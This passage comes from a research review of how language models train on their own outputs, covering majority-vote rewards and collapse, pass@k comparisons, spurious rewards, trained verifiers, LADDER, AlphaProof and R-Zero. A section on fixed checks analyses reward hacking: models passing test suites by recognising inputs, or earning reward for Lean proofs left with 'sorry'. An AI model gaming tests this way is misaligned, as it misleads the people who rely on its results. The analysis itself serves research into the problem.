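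After a correction for the limited number of questions, the average vote update and the average answer-key update pointed the same way, within the margin of error. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made the correct answer more likely on an estimated 82% of them.

Deliberately corrupting the rewards produced the same pattern. Randomly reversing up to 30% of them left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share systematically, by punishing the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, ruined it.

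This explains the early success well and shows why calculations for a single question are incomplete. But votes are still not as good as correct answers, since the run with the answer key finished ahead on problems outside the training set. The measurements of vote errors also cover only the starting model and steps 10 and 20, long before the collapses that other groups saw. Shared errors don't cancel, and a final answer that earns full reward on every question would be an extreme case of one.

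Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail where many questions provoke the same misconception, or where training returns to the same questions until errors build up. The second prediction is hard to reconcile with the fact that the model did not collapse when trained repeatedly on the 32 wrongly labelled problems.

### Ways of delaying the collapse

If the harm comes from labels that change with the model, one remedy is to fix the labels before training. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question, then used those answers throughout training. This worked about as well as constantly updating the votes and was much more stable. Giving the same answer to every question no longer earns a high reward, because the stored answers differ from question to question.

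Training on the easiest third of the DAPO problems also worked. The model kept improving through three passes and did about as well as it did when trained on the full set with the answer key. Shafayat and colleagues could pick out the easy problems without knowing any answers, by measuring how strongly the model's sampled answers agreed. Their simplest remedy was to stop training when performance peaked, which happened at about the same step on every test. They needed correct answers for 1% of the problems, or about 170, to find that step.

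Other groups changed the vote. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model also answers a rephrased version of each question, and its answers to each version supply the labels for the other. On three Qwen models trained on MATH, the accuracy of ordinary votes fell sharply, while the accuracy of the paired votes held steady.

Pan and colleagues had the model check its own majority answers and dropped questions on which most of the checks were negative. They trained it as a checker by treating the majority answer as right and the least common answer as wrong. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of questions with a correct label rose from 75% to 88%. Across three models, average scores on first attempts were 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with TTRL, and 4.7 to 5.9 points higher when the model could revise an answer after checking it. This success is surprising because the checker learned from the same votes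 it was supposed to correct. It may have worked because the least common answer is nearly always wrong, which gives the checker some reliable examples.

#### Some models last longer than others

How long the rewards stay accurate depends heavily on the starting model. In tests by He and colleagues, almost none of the rewards were correct by step 40 for Llama 3.1 8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A 1.5B model already fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Larger models were not safer, as Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

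Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar divide between model families when they trained on very few problems, on wrong labels and on the model's own signals. Trained on eight mathematics problems with correct answers, Llama 3.2 3B nearly reached its maximum reward in 55 steps, by which point it had gained 11 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 30 points. The Llama model memorised the eight answers faster, often with reasoning that didn't support them. Its answers were also more varied, so lack of variety wasn't the problem. When Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned the base version of Llama on written-out reasoning, it then improved in all three settings.

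He and colleagues turned this difference into a test. They count how many steps they can train a model on votes before fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key, and the test used less than a fifth as much generated text as that training. By their definition, checking whether a reward is correct requires comparing it with the answer key, although they say the test needs no correct answers.

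### A guarantee about confidence

In early 2026, Fu, Wang and colleagues offered a more favourable theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026). They analyse a loop in which the reward is the log-probability that the current model assigns to its own response. They prove that a single round can fail badly if the starting model spreads its probability thinly across many responses. They argue that repeated rounds overcome a poor start because its influence shrinks exponentially.

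The theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final model still gives its own likeliest response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this share is at most

1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

T is the number of rounds, n is the number of samples in each round, and κ₀ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model. The value c is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round. The margin γ measures how far that response stays ahead of the second most likely one. The proof assumes that c and γ are above zero in every round, and that the kind of model used can represent the ideal result of each update.

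The second term in the brackets contains the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with T. But c is a minimum that includes the starting model, so κ₀ is at most 1/c. The second term is therefore no larger than the first even after one round, and further rounds can at most halve the total. A poor starting model also makes c small, which keeps the first term large. As it stands, the bound supports repetition much more weakly than Fu and colleagues claim.

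The larger limitation is that the theorem guarantees confidence, not correctness. "Likeliest response" means the response to which the final model gives the highest probability, which may be neither the original model's likeliest response nor the right answer. The collapsed model that gives every question the same answer could meet this standard if it also wrote the same text each time. The theorem also doesn't cover Meta's self-rewarding models, despite their name, because they graded each answer in writing instead of using its probability.

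### The other "model collapse"

Fu and colleagues present their result as a safeguard against "model collapse", but the term usually refers to a different problem in models that learn from text written by earlier models, as might happen when AI writing fills the web. A 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues made the term well known. In the process it describes, each generation is trained to imitate a sample of the last one's output. Rare words, facts and styles drop out of the sample by chance, and the next generation can't recover them.

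That process uses no reward and does not select the better outputs. Vote training, by contrast, rewards agreement, and the model fails because it learns to maximize agreement too well. Shafayat and colleagues also call this "collapse", but say it is unclear how far the earlier findings apply to reinforcement learning.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded to the warning about generated text by arguing that the damage depends on replacing the original data with synthetic data in every generation. When they kept the real data and added the synthetic data to it, the collapse no longer occurred.

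Keeping the original data is not enough to protect a model that trains on its own votes. In the experiments on DAPO, the questions were real and never changed, but the model still collapsed because its labels changed as it did. The closest equivalent to keeping the real data is to keep the original model's votes as labels, as Shafayat and colleagues did. This prevents the drift but preserves every mistake in those votes.

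## Do self-trained models solve anything the base model could not?

Most of the gains in the previous sections are in pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. Pass@1 rises when a model learns to solve new problems, but also when it becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, so a higher score could reflect either or both.

Song and colleagues found that pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem 2% of the time and another 50%, and training changes these rates to 0% and 95%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, while average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50%. Rates of 20% and 75% after training would give the same average pass@1, but an average pass@128 of almost 100%.

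Researchers who want to know what a model can reach therefore compare pass@k before and after training, with k in the hundreds or thousands.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for reinforcement learning with answer keys. Many people expected such training to teach language models new strategies, as reinforcement learning had done for programs that play Go. Several members of the team, including Andrew Zhao and Gao Huang, also worked on Absolute Zero.

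The 2025 paper "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook the trained models on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts per problem. In one training run tracked throughout, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

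A model given 128 attempts could reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the problems that each model had solved less than 5% of the time. Each model had 25 such problems on GSM8K. The base model had written at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had done so for five out of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by accident.

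They also tested a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It scored well above its base model at every k, so the method can detect when training lets a model solve problems its base model could not.

Their broadest claim, that all the reasoning in the trained models already existed in the base models, is less secure. They based it partly on the high probability the base model gave to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems.

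### What zero correct answers means

A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so it gives some probability to every correct solution of every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that if the number of attempts, k, were astronomically large, even typing random tokens would produce the right reasoning. Saying that the base model can't solve a problem therefore means only that it didn't solve it in k attempts.

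Repeated failures do put an upper limit on the plausible success rate. A model that solves a problem 2.3% of the time has a 5% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so after 128 failures a true rate of 2% is still quite plausible. The equivalent limit is 0.3% after 1,024 straight failures, and about 3/k after k.

It is more useful to ask how much training changes the success rate. If a model went from solving a problem once in 100,000 attempts to once in ten, most people would call that a new ability, although the base model could already solve it. Likewise, a model that can no longer solve a problem in 1,024 attempts after training might still solve it with more.

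### Does longer training reach further?

The main reply to Yue and colleagues was ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method from Liu and colleagues at Nvidia. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they replaced periodically so the model could keep changing. Strozzi (2026) reports in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* that ProRL raised pass@k at both small and large k. The trained model also solved problems that the base model had failed at every k tested, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than any in training.

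Four of the ProRL researchers later worked on *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which reached a less favourable result. (*Progress or Regress?* is by a different group.) *The Invisible Leash* compared models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. A question counted as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the base model did.

| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
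|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of the gains and losses are due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts will solve it in some tests and not others. But testing the same model twice should produce about as many gains as losses, so chance is a poor explanation for 175 losses and only 48 gains.

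The results for single tasks are more mixed than the totals. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts, so longer training seems to have let the model solve problems there that the base model could not. The paper's subtitle was changed in revision from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

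On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems and ProRL solved 83.3%. I would not put much weight on this comparison on its own, because the gap is only three problems. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly hit any given answer within 8,192 tries.

According to *BroRL* (2025), ProRL's model levelled off after 3,000 steps, and further training of the same kind made it worse. Raising the number of attempts at each training problem from 16 to 512 restarted the improvement. This may be because training rewards only correct solutions, and a larger group of attempts is more likely to contain one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct solution, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. *BroRL* reports higher average scores, which don't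 show whether the model learned to solve new problems.

The training method also affects what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on worked solutions. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored much higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.1%). Fine-tuning matched or raised the base model's reach on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. This fits the result with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, since a model can learn from a worked solution that it would hardly ever have written itself.

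The dispute continues. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly answers the question in Yue and colleagues' title.

### A test made of the base models' failures

On many standard benchmarks, a base model solves nearly every problem when given 1,024 attempts, which leaves little for training to add. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond*, a benchmark drawn from problems that base models fail. They began with 53,682 competition problems and removed those with ambiguous answers and those that a 7B model could solve in 16 attempts. They then kept only the problems for which a stronger model reproduced the official answer. The final set has 181 problems, including 41 that no base model solved in 1,024 attempts. The problems are not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of 4 out of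 10.

Each trained model is tested on the problems that its own base model failed. Its score, called the expansion rate, is the share of those problems that it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts.

| Trained model | Training | Problems the base model failed | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
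| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

The extra training between ProRL's two versions let the model solve two more problems. Skywork did better, perhaps because its training encouraged more varied answers. The distilled models had different base models and training data, so the comparison with them is rough, but the gap in results is very large.

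This design would show some expansion even without any training. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, the problem has a 37% chance of ending up among its failures, and the same model then has a 63% chance of solving it in another 1,024 attempts. The test also can't detect problems that the model can no longer solve after training, because it includes only problems the base model failed to solve.

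### What changes without an answer key

All of these studies concern training with an outside check. Strozzi's own experiment is closer to the loops in this report because the model trained only on programs it had written, but the experiment also had a perfect checker. The model, based on Qwen3-4B, received two examples of a text transformation and had to write a short program that also worked on further examples. An interpreter ran each program, and the ones that worked became training data.

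After two rounds of training, the model solved 53.0% of the easier tasks within eight attempts, up from 46.0%. Within 64 attempts, it solved 61.5%, down from 68.0%. The same pattern appeared on harder tasks and in all four repetitions of the training. Strozzi also found that the model appeared to score zero on some types of task only because the samples were too small. On larger samples, it solved 5% to 38% of these tasks.

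A model that trains on its own confidence or on votes among its own answers has a further disadvantage, because this training makes rare correct solutions even rarer, while training with an answer key rewards them. Practice on other problems could still help indirectly, but there is no obvious reason to expect self-training to expand the range of problems a model can solve more than training with correct answers does.

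### Random rewards that raised scores

Some gains on familiar benchmarks did not require a meaningful reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score. These rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

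Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the upward and downward pushes on each token should cancel. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit in GRPO that stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20% without exceeding 1, so the limit never blocks its rises but does block some of its falls. On balance, this makes tokens that were already likely more likely.

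Qwen 2.5 already often reasoned by writing Python code, without running it, and training with random rewards raised the share of answers that did so from 65% to more than 90%. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, explained in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that accuracy rose along with the use of code, and that much of the training therefore just made the model use code more often.

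Other researchers suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random rewards, reversed rewards and rewards for popular wrong answers, and found that only correct rewards gave steady gains on a benchmark free of leaked problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes parts of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model's answer goes from wrong to right during training, which assumes part of the conclusion.

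Contamination is probably not the full explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, for which it almost never wrote code before or after training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training problems had not leaked into Qwen, though the test problems could have. It also finds that the limit on updates mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits.

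Under either explanation, a higher MATH-500 score is weak evidence that a Qwen2.5 model learned anything from the reward. The best-known results for TTRL and Intuitor came from Qwen2.5 models, so a fair test of such methods needs a control run with random rewards.

### Gains in a model that never trained

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, applied a stricter control to self-training. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, with 256 problems a round, and tested it each time with 128 attempts per problem. They also ran the same tests on a frozen copy of the model, so any change in its scores had to come from the measurement.

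The frozen model failed 25 of the 60 AIME 2025 and 2026 problems in all 128 attempts, then solved seven of those 25 in a second test. By MATH-Beyond's definition, this is a 28% expansion of the model's abilities, although it was not trained between the tests. On the same measure, STaR scored 32%, and three runs of training on majority votes scored 36%, 17% and 19%.

Requiring at least two correct answers out of 128 did not eliminate false gains, even though all seven apparent gains had been single correct answers. Each training run began with a test of the untrained model, which gave the researchers 11 such tests and 110 ordered pairs to compare. Across these pairs, the untrained model compared with itself still "expanded" by 5.8% under the stricter rule, more than the 4.8% scored by a run of training on votes.

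They then dropped the cut-off and pooled the 11 tests, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem. For each problem, they used a statistical test to check whether the trained model's success rate was higher than the pool's, correcting for testing many problems at once. When they held out each of the 11 tests in turn and treated it as a trained model, the method found no gains.

#### The comparison with a teacher

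The main experiment varied the source of the training data while keeping the same stream of problems and roughly the same amount of data. In the first version, the model trained on its own solutions that matched the majority vote. In the second, it trained on its own solutions that matched the answer key, as in STaR. The third used solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model. The fourth used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, as TTRL does. The last three columns count the problems on which the model clearly improved, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them in 1,408 attempts.

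| Source of the training signal | AIME accuracy (%) | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, run 1 | 18.0 → 21.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Majority vote, run 2 | 17.8 → 16.3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority vote, run 3 | 17.9 → 18.6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Answer key (STaR) | 17.7 → 19.5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Vote as a reward | 17.6 → 19.2 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
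| Teacher, run 1 | 18.0 → 31.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, run 2 | 17.7 → 32.4 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, run 3 | 17.7 → 33.5 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

On the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, training on the teacher's solutions produced 8 to 11 improvements per run, and self-training produced 0 to 2. Training on the teacher's solutions also raised overall accuracy much more, so Xu and colleagues used a regression to test whether this explained the difference. They found that the teacher's effect was larger on the rarely solved problems than its general effect would predict. The self-training methods showed no such extra effect.

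The result is much weaker for the ten problems the untrained model never solved, which matter most to the question of new abilities. The teacher's three runs together improved five of them, and self-training improved two. With so few problems, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

Xu and colleagues write that no self-trained model got more than one correct answer in 128 on any of those ten problems, which conflicts with the two improvements in their table. One correct answer in 128, against none in 1,408, gives a p-value of about 0.08, well above their test's threshold, so each improvement should have needed at least two correct answers.

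#### What the training took away

To look for losses, the team assembled 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time. It counted a problem as lost if the success rate fell from at least 50% to below about 41%. This is a milder loss than in *The Invisible Leash*, since the model may still solve the problem fairly often.

The model trained with STaR gained 149 problems and lost 106, while its average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 60.6%. The model trained on votes gained 145 and lost 88. The frozen model typically lost eight. For both trained models, the success rate on more than half of the lost problems fell by more than the frozen model's rate changed on any single problem, so most of the losses were not small drops across the threshold. However, the researchers deliberately chose problems near that threshold, and the proportion lost would be lower in an ordinary set.

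#### Other ways to get the wrong answer

Xu and colleagues count seven measurement failures, including the one-answer threshold and trusting a single test of the frozen model. Another failure came from taking one answer per problem with randomness switched off, which many people assume gives the same result every time. On 200 MATH-500 problems, the frozen model then appeared to learn six and forget nine. Most of these changes came from the server processing requests in batches. When the team sent requests one at a time, changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4.

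Length limits caused a different error. The model that learned from the teacher picked up its long-winded style, and the share of its answers cut off by the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The test counted those answers as wrong, which made the most effective method appear to do the most harm. Small samples also misled the team. A pilot with 112 problems was too small to distinguish the methods. A check with ten harmful requests suggested that self-training had lowered the model's refusal rate by 10 points, but the drop disappeared with 50 requests.

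The last failure was relying on one training run. On a smaller set of problems, training on votes lost 0.55 problems for each one gained in the first run, but 1.53 and 1.33 in the next two. Reinforcement learning on votes was even more erratic. On AIME, all three runs ended with the model repeating itself endlessly, after one, two and three rounds. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the model broke down, so monitoring the vote would have given no warning.

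The study was also short. It covered three rounds and about 270 updates, compared with thousands of steps in ProRL, and each update changed only a small set of added weights. All the main results come from one model family, and the 1,163 problems were probably in its pretraining data. Like the other experiments here, the study used a small open model, far less capable than the systems that proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026. Xu and colleagues conclude that self-training in this form does not enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before, but they do not claim that it never could. Even that conclusion is a little strong, because ten problems are weak evidence.

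## How much depends on a check from outside the model?

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a model improved far more from a stronger teacher's solutions than from its own. An answer key provides less information than a teacher's full solutions because it shows only whether each answer is correct. But work on self-correction in 2023 found that even this information could determine whether a model's revisions helped or hurt.

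### Second thoughts in 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a question, review the answer for mistakes, and answer again. This did not change the models' weights, so it was not self-training. Earlier papers had reported large gains from similar procedures, but some had used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right.

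With an answer key to determine which answers to change, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself, its accuracy fell to 75.1% after one review and 74.7% after two. GPT-4's accuracy, also without the key, fell from 95.5% to 89.0%.

With the answer key, the process stops when the model answers correctly, so only wrong answers get another try. Without it, the model also reviews its correct answers, and on GSM8K it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On CommonsenseQA, using the key raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 89.7%, but guessing could account for most of that gain. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, two random guesses among the options not yet ruled out would have raised the score to 87.9%.

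### Training a model to check its own work

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had only been prompted to review their work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. Three Qwen2.5 models wrote solutions to competition problems and then judged whether each solution was right. A script compared the final answers with reference answers and rewarded correct verdicts. The training used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and gave no reward for solving the problems.

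Models that had practised judging still solved about as many problems as models that had practised solving. Across six benchmarks, the 1.5B model averaged 21.7% after practice at judging and 20.2% after practice at solving. For the 7B model, the figures were 38.4% and 38.9%. The 7B model that had practised judging also needed about a quarter as many tokens as the one that had practised solving. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model which can recognise its own errors writes fewer pointless checks. The result should be treated with some caution, since random rewards have also raised Qwen2.5 scores on mathematics.

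Their paper argues that learning to verify solutions helps a model solve problems, but that learning to solve problems doesn't teach it to verify solutions. That holds for the two smaller models. But practice at solving raised the 7B models' accuracy in verifying another model's solutions by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points gained from practice at verifying.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, wanted a verifier that could also identify what was wrong. A model can often find a mistake in a solution by comparing it with a correct one, and their method relies on this. One copy of Qwen3-8B is given the problem, an attempt and the reference solution, and writes a critique. A second copy is given only the problem and the attempt, and is trained to write what the first copy would have written. It is also rewarded when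 its verdict agrees with the answer key.

On new problems, the trained verifier works without a reference solution. It criticises the solver's attempt, the solver revises it, and they repeat this for up to 20 rounds. On problems that Qwen3-8B normally solved less than 20% of the time, accuracy reached 27.4% with the trained verifier, compared with 20.6% when an untrained copy wrote the critiques. On science questions that the model had never solved in its initial attempts, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with the untrained one.

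Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver inside this loop. They started from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded it when its final answer after feedback was correct. The table gives its accuracy on hard mathematics problems.

| Training of the solver | First attempt (%) | After 20 rounds of feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
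| The same, then training with its own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| The same, then training with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The first attempts improved even though no verifier was present. Most of that improvement also appeared when the model criticised itself without seeing a reference solution. But the reward in this version still came from comparing final answers with the answer key.

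In 2023, GPT-3.5 needed the answer key for each question to benefit from a second try. These newer models need the key only in training, and can then check their work on questions without it. In the self-criticism version, training requires only the final answer to each question, not a full solution.

### Why some checks hold up

A majority vote over a model's answers and the model's own judgment of them both change whenever its weights change. A compiler, numerical test or proof checker judges the same answer the same way in every round, however confident the model has become. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, cite chess and Go programs, which can generate all their own games while the rules still determine who won. In their terms, a loop is closed when its data, targets and evaluator all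 come from the same model, and removing people from the loop is not enough to close it.

A check can stay fixed and still be incomplete. A compiler establishes only that a program is well formed. A test suite tries particular inputs, and a program can pass by recognising those inputs and returning the expected outputs. Lean, a widely used proof checker, is much stricter, but it checks a theorem only as translated into its formal language. If the translation is wrong, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also lets a user leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", which produces a warning, or assume an extra axiom. A training program that ignored these gaps and axioms would reward proofs that don't establish the theorem.

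The reinforcement learning formula from the first section helps predict when a model will learn such tricks. Suppose it solves a problem properly in 10% of attempts and fools the test in 0.1%. Both kinds of attempt earn a reward of 1, so training makes both more common and leaves the ratio between them at 100 to 1. But on a problem the model can't solve, only the trick earns a reward. With β = 1, its odds grow by a factor of 2.7 in each ideal round, so it rises from 0.1% of attempts to 52% after seven rounds. The habit could then spread to problems the model could have solved properly.

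A weak test therefore does the most damage on hard problems, which are also where people most want a self-improving model to make progress.

### Integrals and formal proofs

Integration suits this kind of training because an answer is much easier to check than to find. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) had a model write progressively easier variants of an integral, train on them, and work back towards the original. A program checked the answers numerically and supplied the rewards. Llama 3.2 3B went from solving 1% of a set of undergraduate integrals to 82%.

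Suppose the model must integrate x cos x. The correct answer is x sin x + cos x, and a common slip gives x sin x − cos x. A computer can check the answer by numerically estimating the area under the curve between 0 and 1, which is about 0.382. The correct answer gives the same value, while the slip gives 1.301. But the wrong answer 0.382x would also pass this test, so a sound check needs several intervals.

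A numerical check also makes bad questions fairly harmless. If the model writes a variant that has no solution in ordinary functions, every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing. With a majority vote, the most common answer to that question would become a training label.

In the same paper, Simonds and Yoshiyama trained a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 73% on the qualifying test for MIT's annual integration contest. Further practice on variants of the test questions raised its score to 90%. They call this step test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, the name Zuo and colleagues gave their method. The shared name is partly misleading, because Zuo and colleagues rewarded agreement among answers, whereas LADDER rewarded answers that passed the numerical check.

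AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), applied the idea to proofs. A language model translated a large collection of mathematics problems into millions of statements in Lean. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements and learned from those that Lean accepted. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

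At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one in the competition. Together with a separate system for geometry, it earned a score equivalent to a silver medal, although the computation took days and people translated the contest problems into Lean. Translation errors matter less in training than they would in the contest, because a proof of a mistranslated practice problem is still a valid proof of a definite statement.

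Both systems generated much of their own training material and improved a great deal by training on it. But this was in fields where people had already written down what counts as a correct answer.

### How much correction is enough?

Zenil and colleagues use a small mathematical model to compare closed loops with corrected ones. Let P be the true distribution of the data and Q_t the model's distribution after t rounds. If a share α_t of each update comes from P and the rest from the model, then

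Q_(t+1) = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t.

Each round removes a fraction α_t of the remaining error. If α_t is always zero, at best the model reproduces itself and the error stays the same.

The outside share can shrink towards zero and the error will still eventually vanish, provided the share shrinks slowly enough that its sum over all rounds grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, and a tenth of the original error remains after nine rounds. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, so 55% of the error remains after nine rounds and it never falls below half.

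The formula greatly simplifies the training of a language model. It treats the model as a table of probabilities, assumes that the outside data are right, and leaves out finite samples, rewards and invented questions. Zenil and colleagues point out that it doesn't fit a proof checker, because a checker can correct a loop even when nearly all the text comes from the model. The formula does rebut the narrow claim that a loop must always keep some fixed minimum share of outside data.

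In a related experiment, a statistical compression method predicted the next bit of a sequence better than a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but was no better at recovering the mechanism that had generated the sequence. In this setting there was one exact rule to find. The result gives little idea of how often a large model trained on mathematics or conversation predicts well without finding the underlying rules.

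### R-Zero over ten rounds

R-Zero offers a more realistic test of a loop without an outside check. A Challenger writes mathematics questions and a Solver answers them by vote. In *Questioning the Questions* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues, including R-Zero's first author, ran it for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth.

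To find out why, the team had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, examine 200 generated questions from each round. It judged 76.5% of them valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. The rest contradicted themselves, lacked necessary information, had no solution, or were faulty in other ways. To give an invented example, a question might ask for the length of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 30, but a rectangle with that perimeter can have an area of at most 25.

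R-Zero's filter made this worse because it keeps questions that the Solver answers inconsistently, and impossible questions tend to get inconsistent answers. After filtering, only 27.6% of the fifth round's questions were valid.

To test whether the invalid questions were doing harm, the team took 1,273 generated questions, 507 of them invalid, and had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the invalid ones while changing their difficulty as little as possible. A model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91 at the end, and one trained on the original set averaged 46.54. The invalid questions had cancelled nearly all the benefit of the training.

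Invalid questions can't be the whole explanation, though. About half of the questions were valid by the tenth round, more than in the fifth, but the Solver's majority answer was right on only 2% of those valid questions.

The questions had also become repetitive. The five most common types of exercise made up 17% of the Solver's training questions in the first round and 69% by the fifth. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, so the Challenger could avoid the penalty by rephrasing. In one sample, the penalty split a single type of exercise into 22 groups.

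### What R-Quest added

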